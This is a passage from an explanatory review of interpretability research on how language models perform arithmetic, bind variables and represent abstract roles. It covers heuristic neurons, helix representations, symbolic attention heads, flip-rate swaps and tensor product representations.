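Each heuristic promotes many numbers, but 158 is the only number that all three promote. Other heuristics contribute indirectly. A neuron that responds when the first operand is even, as 226 is, cannot identify the answer, but later neurons can use that information.

To test whether the model needed the heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one heuristic to zero. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the heuristic covered, and by less on other problems. In the table, removing the third heuristic would leave 158, 168 and 178 tied, though further heuristics could still break the tie. The heuristics are also unreliable. For example, a neuron for even first operands may be active for most even numbers but not for 226.

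Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from unrelated heuristics. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. These experiments are better evidence than the classification because they show that the labels predict which problems a neuron matters for.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B together added slightly less to the score of the correct answer on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right. A shortage of applicable heuristics did not explain the errors, because more heuristic neurons applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong.

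Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics rather than memorization or an algorithm. With operands from 0 to 300, there are 90,601 possible additions, and a memorizing network would need a separate link for each, but the neurons they found respond to whole families of problems. The heuristics also differ from an algorithm such as column addition, which has steps in a fixed order and works for any numbers. They work in parallel, and their combined answer is sometimes wrong.

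### Is a heuristic a small rule?

The heuristic "if the result is between 150 and 180, favor the numbers in that range" is a rule in some respects. It applies to more than 4,000 subtractions with operands up to 300, regardless of nearly everything else about them, and it affects the model's answer. But it is not an abstract rule, because it refers to particular numbers, much as "green things are daxes" refers to a particular color. The heuristic for equal operands is closer to an abstract rule. In subtraction, some of its neurons promote the answer 0 whenever the operands match, which resembles the rule x − x = 0.

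A deeper problem with calling the range neuron a heuristic is that the label describes when the neuron is active, but not how the network combines the operands to activate it. The neuron responds to the result of the subtraction, but the prompt contains only 226 and 68. For the neuron to be active here and inactive for "226 − 168 =", the network must already have subtracted the numbers, at least roughly. If its vectors represented each number's size along a line, it could do this by adding the first size with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1. Similarly, a neuron for results that end in 8 needs information from the last digits of both operands.

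### Addition by rotation

A rival account explains this step by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, which we can find by adding the angles of the hour hand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a small network trained on this kind of addition learned to represent numbers as points on circles and to add their angles.

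Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that general language models do something similar. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on additions of numbers from 0 to 99. They approximated the models' vector for a number *a* with nine values. One was *a* itself, and the other eight were

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

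Each value of T, called a period, corresponds to a circle. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit are at the same point. To add 18 and 4, take their angles, 288 and 144 degrees. The sum is 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 22. A network could combine the angles with the formula

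cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, while the circle with period 100 and the straight line help distinguish numbers with the same last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the representation a helix because a circle combined with a line forms a spiral.

They used patching to test whether GPT-J used these values. They gave the model a prompt with the wrong first number, then inserted the vector for the correct number. This raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34 points. Inserting the nine-value approximation instead raised it by 7.21 points, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial of similar complexity. The helix therefore preserved most of the information that GPT-J used for addition. Further patching suggested that layers 14 to 18 turned the helices for the two operands into one for their sum, and that layers 19 to 27 converted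 it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combined the two helices. They also acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use together. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the periodic features found in earlier work as part of a more complex mechanism.

Periodic patterns alone do not show that a network calculates by rotation. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of model they examined, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. An LSTM had a stronger pattern at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a simple classifier could identify a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than chance. With the transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The case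 for rotation therefore depends on interventions like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark.

### Are the heuristics parts of a clock?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the two accounts partly describe the same neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responded to sums of an even and an odd number, and another that responded to sums of two even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would classify such neurons as remainder heuristics, while on the clock account these neurons indicate positions on the circle with period 2.

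These two neurons belonged to a set of 28 in one layer that Feucht and colleagues divided into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs of each group added up to a vector that pointed to the sum's position on the corresponding circle. Removing all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. When they instead removed all the other neurons in that layer's fully connected part, accuracy was still 86 percent.

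Llama used the same neurons to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It first added 6 and 8 to get 14, then converted 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues patched values from month questions into ordinary additions, the model answered with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and never with a month. The neurons therefore performed addition whether the numbers stood for months, weekdays, hours or just numbers, which is hard to explain by separate associations for each subject.

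Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a different organization, with groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In one example, they ran the model on "347 + 231 =", whose answer is 578, but set the units group to the values it takes on "261 + 512 =", whose answer is 773. The model's answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps in additions gave exactly the intended answer 51 percent of the time for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds.

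Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of these groups. In a small sample, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one for even results belonged to the units group. But the digit groups do not perform all of column addition. When the inserted units should have carried 1 to the tens, the last digit usually changed without the carry. About 60 percent of the neurons in a layer also belonged to one of the groups, so many detailed mechanisms are compatible with the groups' existence.

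The heuristics also seem not to depend on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a set of important neurons shared across the formats. When the 8-billion-parameter model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run corrected over 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

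The copied activity came from a run in which the model had already solved the same problem, which makes this result less surprising. It shows that these neurons carry the answer in every format, but not how they calculate it. The heuristics were less stable than the neurons. On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to describe single neurons or groups of them. A neuron for odd results is a narrow heuristic, but several such neurons may together carry out one general operation. The table for 158 shows how this could work, since an approximate size and a few remainders are enough to identify a number. Anthropic's researchers reported a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit.

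For addition, the evidence now favors a shared operation over a collection of unrelated heuristics, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence is weaker for other operations. In GPT-J, the helix preserved less of the relevant information for integer division and for multiplication by 1.5. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

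### What errors can reveal

Errors do not show that a network lacks a general operation, because an operation can fail when the values it works on are inexact. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research that attributes errors in ten-digit additions to noise. If the noise pushes the internal signal for a carry across a boundary between digits, the answer is off by one.

Errors are more informative when a particular shortcut predicts them. Some models write the digits of a sum from left to right, so they must choose the first digit before writing the others. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models do this by looking only one digit ahead. This is not enough for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and carry to the hundreds only if the units also carry. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for sums of more numbers, where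 carries are more complicated. It therefore predicts the difficulty that models have with these longer sums.

### How a network learned to follow variables

Arithmetic can also depend on variable binding. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that a small model used the same circuit to add two numbers whether they appeared directly or as the values of variables. In the second case, the model first had to find each variable's value.

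In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs and tracked how it learned to find the values of variables. Each program had 16 lines that assigned a digit or another variable to a variable, and a 17th line that named the variable whose value the network had to output. If a program contained the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and the last line named *z*, the network had to follow the chain from *z* to *q* to *b* to 8. Chains had up to four steps, and other chains served as distractions.

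The network's accuracy on new programs rose in three phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | Main behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | About 12% | Gives digits, but without a system |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favors digits from the first two lines |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99.9% by the end | Finds the right value wherever it is |

In the second phase, the network was right over 90 percent of the time when the answer was on the first line, and about 65 percent when it was on the second. Relying on these early lines was a useful shortcut because the programs were weighted toward long chains, which often began near the top. Five more training runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases.

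On repetition detection, by contrast, T5 kept using its association between letters and classes, which left few training errors to correct. The network that favored early lines was still wrong 44 percent of the time, which may be why it later learned a general mechanism.

### The shortcut survives

Wu and colleagues used patching to see how the trained network found its answers. They changed the digit at the start of the relevant chain, for example from 8 to 3, and ran the network on the altered program. They then inserted internal values from this run into the run on the original program, one part of the network at a time. Wherever this changed the answer from 8 to 3, the inserted values carried the digit.

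The digit took one of two routes through the network. In most programs, it moved along the chain, from "b = 8" to "q = b" to "z = q", in the network's middle layers. Some attention heads specialized in these steps, and one handled both the second and the third. But when the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the digit went straight to the final position in the earliest layers, as if the network had not followed the chain.

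The second route was the old shortcut. It remained active throughout training, and patching it changed the answer in over 80 percent of programs with the answer on the first line. The shortcut for the second line was important only early on. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the first-line shortcut and overrides it when necessary. Training probably left the first-line shortcut in place because, once the general mechanism corrected its mistakes, the shortcut no longer caused errors that the learning algorithm could reduce.

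The two routes gave nearly perfect results on programs like those in training, but they generalized differently. Wu and colleagues tested the network on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The network also followed chains of up to 13 steps, over three times the longest in training, when the answer was on the third line or later, but it did worse on long chains that began on the first line.

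One network can therefore contain both a general mechanism and a shortcut and use them for different inputs, so it is misleading to ask whether the network as a whole has learned a rule. A score of 99.9 percent does not show that the same mechanism produced all the answers. Finding a heuristic also does not rule out a general mechanism, since a researcher who had patched only programs with the answer on the first line would have found only the shortcut. Researchers need to report results separately for inputs that the network might handle with different mechanisms, as Wu and colleagues did for each line.

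The general mechanism did not depend on particular assignments appearing in training. When Wu and colleagues left 10 percent of the variable-digit combinations out of training, the network learned just as well and handled the missing combinations. But every letter and digit still occurred in training, so this experiment does not show whether the network could bind a value to an unfamiliar variable name.

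## Looking inside for roles that do not depend on the token

A network that follows an abstract rule needs to represent an item's role the same way whatever the item is. In "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", for example, the last syllable has the role "same as the first", and the network should have one representation of that role for both. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such representations in several networks and used various controls to check that they were not tied to particular tokens.

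### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 13 language models on the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiment. A prompt gave complete examples made of arbitrary tokens, such as "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by an unfinished one, "ks ixe", which the model had to complete with "ks". No token appeared in more than one example. After two examples, Llama 3.1 70B was right 95 percent of the time. Learned links between these particular tokens can't explain this accuracy, because the researchers combined the tokens at random.

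Yang and colleagues attribute the success to three kinds of attention head:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third token of each example with the two before it and represent its role.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these roles to predict the role of the missing token.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that fills this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

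In a symbol abstraction head, the attention scores depend on which tokens match, but the vector the head adds mostly represents a position. For the last token of "iac ilege iac", the head adds the information that the matching token is in the first position, not that it is "iac". The retrieval heads later supply the token itself.

The main control against association changes the rule while keeping the same tokens and the same correct answer:

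| Run | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| ABA, with values patched in from ABB | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ixe, if the values represent the role |

The patched values come from the last token of each complete example, which is "iac" or "ptest" in both runs. If these values represent only the token, patching should change nothing. If they represent the token's role, the model should treat the examples as ABB and complete "ks ixe" with "ixe". That answer is wrong in both original runs, so patching can't simply have copied it from one run to the other.

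To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "ks" from its score for "ixe", before and after patching:

s = (score(ixe) − score(ks)) after patching − (score(ixe) − score(ks)) before patching

If the difference rises from −4 to −1, s is 3, although the model still prefers "ks". A positive s therefore shows an influence on the answer, even if the answer stays the same. In Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest single symbol abstraction head had an s of only about 0.5. But the heads were important as a group. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Switching off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only after almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

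Another possible explanation is ordinary induction heads, which form a kind of association within the prompt by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. But heads that scored highly as symbolic induction heads were hardly more likely than others to behave this way (correlation 0.11).

The patching control used the same tokens in both runs, so it could not distinguish a general code from a separate code for every combination, such as "iac matches iac in first place". Patching would transfer either one equally well. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads. It was over 98 percent correct on completely different tokens, so part of the code was the same for all tokens. The outputs also retained some information about the tokens. However, this result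 does not establish that the model uses the shared part, because a classifier can detect information that the model does not use.

Nine of the 13 models were almost perfect after ten examples, and all nine had the three kinds of head. The other four were versions of GPT-2, which did poorly on the task and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three steps operating well before models became accurate. Inserting internal values from prompts with more examples into one-example prompts raised accuracy from 17 to 88 percent, so the models already had much of the mechanism and the examples strengthened it.

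GPT-2 differs from the newer models in size, age and training text, so this comparison can't show why the heads develop. Small networks trained from scratch are better for studying that. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) showed that even a two-layer model can learn such abstract patterns.

### Swapping roles by subtraction and addition

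Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the same patterns and varied the training data. They also devised an intervention that closes the gap in the patching control. Their networks used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 model but started from random weights. Each five-token prompt contained one complete three-token example and the first two tokens of the next. The correct answer to "k b k m d" is *m*, and to "k b b m d" it is *d*.

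The intervention concerns the third token, which determines the rule. Li and Webb averaged the network's internal vectors for this token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Because the tokens were the same, the two averages differed only in what the rule contributed. On a new ABA prompt, they changed the third token's vector z in every layer:

z ← z − average(ABA) + average(ABB)

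On an ABB prompt, the researchers subtracted the ABB average and added the ABA average. On an ABA prompt, they did the reverse. Suppose the averages are [1, 0] for ABA and [0, 1] for ABB, and the third token's vector in an ABA prompt is [1.3, 0.4]. The swap changes it to [0.3, 1.4]. The part specific to the token, [0.3, 0.4], stays the same, and only the role changes.

The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the network, after the swap, gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. Li and Webb used up to 400 prompts per measurement. The swap works only if the network represents the role similarly across tokens. If ABA raised the first number for half of the tokens and lowered it for the other half, the differences would cancel out in the averages and the swap would do nothing.

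| What varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks with high flip rates also had symbol abstraction heads like those of the large language models. In the network that Li and Webb examined most closely, three heads in the first layer passed the control in which the rule changes and the token stays the same. But they found no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, so the small network recognizes the rule as the large models do but applies it differently. To trace how, they trained classifiers on one rule and tested them on the other. In the first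 five layers, the network's vectors represented which of the last two tokens was A and which was B, whatever the rule. From the eighth layer on, the vectors represented which of the two was the correct answer.

### Accurate networks with a flip rate near zero

The networks with 200 training prompts learned those prompts but failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The low rates for small vocabularies are more revealing because those networks did generalize. When accuracy first reached 95 percent, Li and Webb measured flip rates of 0 in networks with 50 tokens and 5 percent in networks with 100. Judging by accuracy alone, a researcher could not have distinguished these networks from ones with flip rates close to 100 percent.

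Counting the possible examples suggests how they managed. With V tokens, there are V × (V − 1) possible ABA examples and as many ABB examples. Each network in the vocabulary experiment had 2 million training prompts.

| Vocabulary | Possible examples | Average occurrences of each in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | Close to 100% |
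| 10,000 | About 200 million | 0.01 | Close to 100% |

With 50 tokens, a network could learn a separate link from each example to its rule, much like the 30 detectors that would solve the three-letter repetition task. With 10,000 tokens, training covers at most 1 percent of the examples, so such links would be useless for nearly all new prompts.

The same reasoning may explain the effect of more rules. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens, such as ABABA and ABCCC, and three of them used three different tokens. With a vocabulary of 100, the ten rules allow about 3 million possible examples, up from 19,800. More rules may therefore have helped by making a table too large, rather than by teaching the network something about rules in general.

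Li and Webb describe the early solution as relying on first-order statistics, meaning facts about single tokens. But in these experiments every token was equally likely in either role, so no single token could reveal the rule, and the network must have used at least pairs of tokens. Li and Webb inferred the network's solution from the low flip rate and did not work out how it operated.

A flip rate near zero also does not prove that a network lacks the rule. The swap changes one position by a fixed amount, so it would miss the rule if the network compared the tokens at another position or represented the outcome in a way that averages do not capture.

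### When tokens reveal their role

The other accurate networks with a low flip rate had learned from tokens that each filled only one role. Suppose the letters *a* to *j* fill only role A in training, and *k* to *t* only role B. The network must answer "a k a b m" with *b* and "a k k b m" with *m*. It can do this without comparing letters, using the third letter alone to decide which letter to copy: the fourth if the third is from *a* to *j*, or the fifth if it is from *k* to *t*.

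Li and Webb varied the share of tokens tied in this way from none to all and tested the networks with the roles reversed, much like the vocabulary flip on T5. In "k a k m b", the correct answer under the rule is still *m*, but a network that associates late letters with the fifth position would answer *b*. With a vocabulary of 100 and every token tied to a role, networks were almost perfect on ordinary prompts but failed on reversed ones. Networks with larger vocabularies did well on reversed prompts regardless of how many tokens were tied.

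A network could still pass this test with a shortcut, by answering with whichever of the last two letters belongs to the same half of the alphabet as the third. For "k a k m b" this gives *m*, which is correct, but the network has matched two groups of letters without detecting that *k* occurs twice. When every token is tied to a role, this shortcut works both in training and after the reversal.

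The flip rate in this experiment fell from 98 percent to near zero as more tokens were tied to a role, but Li and Webb measured it on reversed prompts, whereas the near-perfect accuracy was for ordinary ones. The small vocabularies are therefore the clearer case of accuracy without a shared role, since their flip rates and accuracy both come from ordinary prompts. It is also unclear why the flip rate started as high as 98 percent. The training curves for this experiment come from networks with 100 tokens, and such networks had a flip rate of only 5 percent in the vocabulary experiment. Li and Webb trained the networks in the role experiment on 5 million prompts instead of 2 million and may have measured them later in training, but they do not explain the difference.

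### A late change of mechanism

Networks with 50 or 100 tokens changed their early solution later in training. When Li and Webb kept training them long after accuracy had leveled off, the flip rate rose sharply. For the standard 12-layer network with 50 tokens, this rise took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95 percent accuracy. With 500 tokens or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together.

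A network can therefore pass the same test first without a detectable shared role and later with one. Accuracy hardly changes, so this difference cannot be detected from the test score.

A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, skipped the early solution. It took longer to reach 95 percent accuracy on 50 tokens, but by then its flip rate was already 96 percent. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical solution. On this view, either a larger table or a smaller network can push training toward the rule.

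### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to symbolic mechanisms because it compares tokens and can fetch one from wherever it is. Li and Webb tested whether attention is necessary. With 10,000 tokens, the flip rate stayed at 100 percent when they either gave each position its own weights in the fully connected parts or made the network use the same vectors for comparing tokens and for passing on information. It averaged about 90 percent when a small learned network replaced the inner product in the attention scores. A fully connected network with no attention needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer, but its flip rate was 100 percent in all five runs.

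This is compatible with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that fully connected networks fail on unseen tokens, because the proof concerns tokens that never occurred in training, and Li and Webb describe no test with such tokens. They drew new tokens for every prompt from the same vocabulary as in training, so only the combinations were new at test. With 5 million training prompts and 10,000 tokens, each token filled each role in the example and in the unfinished part about 500 times.

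The networks' input also differed from the localist code that the proof assumes, in which a token has separate, unconnected input units for each position. In Li and Webb's network, a token had the same 64-number embedding in every position, so what the network learned about it in one position could help in another. In the reversed-role test with all tokens tied to a role, tokens from role A appeared in the second or fifth position, where they had never appeared in training. With a localist code, the weights for those tokens in those positions would have had no useful training. The fully connected network with 10,000 tokens and shared embeddings passed the test perfectly.

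A zero-shot vocabulary test would show whether these networks can handle entirely new tokens. Until someone runs it, their success shows only that they can represent roles for familiar tokens without attention, which is consistent with the proof.

### Linking names to attributes

Li and Webb also trained networks to answer questions about pairs. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network had to output "tall". The tokens were arbitrary, and their pairings changed from prompt to prompt. Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that language models solve such tasks with binding IDs. The model adds one abstract label to both members of the first pair and another to both members of the second. To answer, it finds the label of the name in the question and then the attribute with the same label.

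The control again kept the answer constant. The correct answer to both "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" is "friendly", but Alice belongs to the first pair in one and the second pair in the other. Patching two heads in the first layer pushed the network toward "tall", as expected if those heads represent the pair's label rather than the name.

To measure the flip rate, the researchers subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair and added the average for the second, or did the reverse. They computed the averages from half of the names and tested them on the other half to see whether they worked for new names. The flip rate was 100 percent for both a transformer and a fully connected network. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it was 23 percent.

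When some tokens served only as names and the rest only as attributes, the flip rate fell to 44 percent. This drop is harder to explain than the one in the ABA task, because fixing each token's role creates no obvious shortcut. Even if "Bob" is always a name, the network still has to find which attribute belongs to Bob. The drop may mean that the network still matched the names but represented the match less uniformly.

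### A formula for a whole structure

ABA patterns have only two roles. McCoy and colleagues looked for roles in longer lists, sentences and computer code, using a formula for how a single vector could represent a whole structure. The formula is a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the team, introduced in 1987:

E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Each f is the vector of a word or other item, and each r is the vector of its role. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in f by every number in r and arranges the results in a matrix. The formula adds the matrices for all items, and W and b convert the sum into a vector of the right size.

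Let *cats* be [1, 2] and *dogs* [3, 1], and let the role of subject be [1, 0] and that of object [0, 1]. If we leave out the verb and write each matrix row by row, "cats chase dogs" gives

cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object = [1, 0 | 2, 0] + [0, 3 | 0, 1] = [1, 3 | 2, 1]

"Dogs chase cats" gives [3, 0 | 1, 0] + [0, 1 | 0, 2] = [3, 1 | 1, 2]. The two sentences now have different representations, whereas adding only the word vectors would have given the same result for both. The word *cats* and the role of subject still have their own vectors, which don't depend on what they are combined with.

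Their method, DISCOVER, tests whether a trained network's vectors have this form. The researchers choose a set of roles and train the formula's word vectors, role vectors, W and b to reproduce the network's own vectors as closely as possible. Then they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and run the rest of the network. If the answers stay correct, the formula has captured the information needed to produce them.

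The null hypothesis is a "bag of words", in which every item has the same role, so the formula represents which items are present but not their order. If this version did as well as the one with distinct roles, there would be no evidence of structure.

### Lists of letters

McCoy and colleagues first trained four kinds of network to copy lists of up to six letters, to reverse them, or to take letters alternately from the two ends, turning "Q M Z V R" into "Q R M V Z". The most successful roles gave each letter's position from both ends, such as "second from the left and fourth from the right". With these roles, replacing the network's vectors left an average of at least 97 percent of answers entirely correct for every combination of network and task, and over 99 percent for all but one combination. The bag of words did poorly throughout.

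The null hypothesis could have passed the test. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which their original order is irrelevant, the bag of words worked reasonably well. A larger number of adjustable values does not explain the success of the position roles. Another scheme, which defined a letter's role by its two neighbors, had 729 roles instead of 21 but did worse.

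A good fit does not show exactly which roles the network uses. If a network represents only positions from the left, roles based on positions from both ends will fit it too, because they contain the same information and more. The results support the general form of the formula more strongly than any particular set of roles.

### Seven language models

For language models, McCoy and colleagues began with the vector of the period after a sentence or list, since the model has already processed all the preceding words. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from this vector alone, then gave that network the formula's vector instead. In all seven models, the formula worked perfectly for simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", with subject, verb and object as the roles. In longer sentences, positions counted from both ends fitted better than grammatical roles, which suggests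 that the period's vector mainly represents word order.

For longer sentences, the reconstructing network did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96 percent of the sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 percent from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the formula's a clean one. Part of the gain is to be expected, because the formula receives every word and position, while the model's vector may have lost some of them. The result still shows that the reconstructing network had learned to read this kind of structure from the real vectors.

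That experiment does not show that the language model itself uses the structure. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the whole changeable part of the prompt with ones computed from the formula, so the model had to answer from those. With roles designed for each task, accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below normal, and the bag of words did worse on all six.

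The researchers chose the roles by analyzing each task themselves. In the code task, for example, one role was "second letter in the list that is the value of *x*". Because the formula is given inputs already analyzed into roles, its success does not explain how GPT-OSS produces such an analysis. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing their work to describing a feather rather than explaining how it grows.

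### Moving an adjective

The formula also predicts how to edit a vector so that one word changes its role. Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists", which GPT-OSS had to put into the present tense. If P is *polite*, the edit is

E′ = E − W(P ⊗ object adjective) + W(P ⊗ subject adjective)

The model should then output "The polite economists stop the tourists", although the word order in its input has not changed. It did so for 98 percent of such edits. The success rate was 95.8 percent for moving a whole relative clause from the object to the subject, 89.2 percent for moving a prepositional phrase, and 97.8 percent for swapping two numbers in a calculation.

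The researchers compute this edit from separate vectors for the word and the role, whereas patching copies values from a run that already contains the desired sentence. Edits that followed word order but not sentence structure had low success rates, so the model was not merely responding to changed positions.

Each edit changed the vectors of all tokens that should contain information about the moved word, including the word's own. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own vector, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but changing a word's role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently represents a word's identity mostly at the word itself and its role across several tokens. A researcher who edited only one position could therefore wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the role.

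### Word-role pairs missing from the formula's training

The formula might fit well even if the network did not combine words with roles. It could have learned a separate vector for each word in each role, with the vector for "cats as subject" unrelated to the one for "cats as object". These vectors would be a large set of associations, like separate detectors for *a* in first place and *a* in second place.

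To test this, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out of the formula's training. For example, the training lists never had *C* in third place, though they did have *C* elsewhere and other letters in third place. The formula should be able to predict the missing pair's vector from these parts if the network combines letters and places systematically, but not if every pair has its own unrelated vector.

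They compared the results with a generous baseline. Suppose a list contains n missing pairs and the formula gets everything else right. It then has n letters left over for n empty places, and a random arrangement is correct with a probability of

1 / n!

The baseline is 100 percent for one missing pair, because only one place is left, so that case cannot test the formula. It is 50 percent for two missing pairs, 17 percent for three and 4 percent for four. With larger numbers of missing pairs, the formula scored well above the baseline for the period vectors of all the language models in the experiment. It also scored above the baseline for every combination of list task and network, except one type of transformer on the task that alternates between the two ends. The same was true for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

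These results are strong evidence that the networks use the same role vectors for different words. But the missing pairs were new only to the formula, because the networks had been trained on the full data. The test therefore does not show that a network could handle a word in a role where that word had never appeared during training.

McCoy and colleagues use this distinction to explain why networks with orderly vectors can still fail when a familiar word appears in a new role, as they often do on COGS, the test with the hedgehog. Training may produce orderly vectors only for the combinations in the training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older model that stores one vector per word. Its vectors were reported to obey the equation *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*. But if *queen* had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place,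 however orderly the others were.

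## Why an associative explanation is hard to rule out

Each kind of test can rule out some associative explanations. Success on a vocabulary flip rules out a link between letters and classes, a large lead over an n-gram model rules out counts of short word sequences, and correct use of an invented word rules out memory of that word. But no test rules out all associative explanations, a problem that Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call the unfalsifiability of non-symbolic explanations. They see no simple solution, because the problem affects every experiment based only on inputs and outputs.

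They call the associative explanations of T5's success with new letters "as of yet unfalsified", which is a weaker claim than the word "unfalsifiability" suggests. They also warn that an explanation can be possible in principle but implausible in practice. T5's success could mean either that it learned an abstract rule or that a network can extend a task to a new vocabulary without one.

### An open-ended family

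The claim that some association produced a network's score is hard to rule out because it covers many possible explanations, and nobody can list them all. If researchers refute a link between letters and classes, a defender of association can propose that the network compares vectors number by number, and after that something else. But each explanation can be tested once someone states it. The bigram explanation of children's questions depended on particular word pairs, and when Kam and colleagues removed those pairs, the model no longer succeeded. Similarly, if a network compares vectors number by number, it should make errors on letters whose vectors are nearly identical.

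It is therefore fair to ask defenders of association which statistic or resemblance the network uses, and which inputs it should get wrong as a result. An explanation that specifies neither is compatible with any result, so it makes no predictions. Defenders of rules should be just as specific, since they can always blame a failure on limited memory, an unfamiliar token or a competing shortcut.

Refuting particular associations still counts in favor of a rule. Suppose the rule starts with a probability of 50 percent, five known associations have 8 percent each, and associations that nobody has thought of have 10 percent between them. If experiments eliminate the five, the probability of the rule becomes

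0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) = 0.83

More experiments on the same five associations cannot further raise confidence that the network uses the rule. Raising it would require a test that a network relying on unknown associations would probably fail too, such as one that varies the inputs so much that few cues other than the rule remain useful.

### Finite vocabularies and unknown training data

Every real system has a finite vocabulary, so a large enough set of associations can agree with a rule on every input of a given length. The 30 detectors do this for strings of three letters. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require 300,000 detectors, which is not many for a model with billions of weights.

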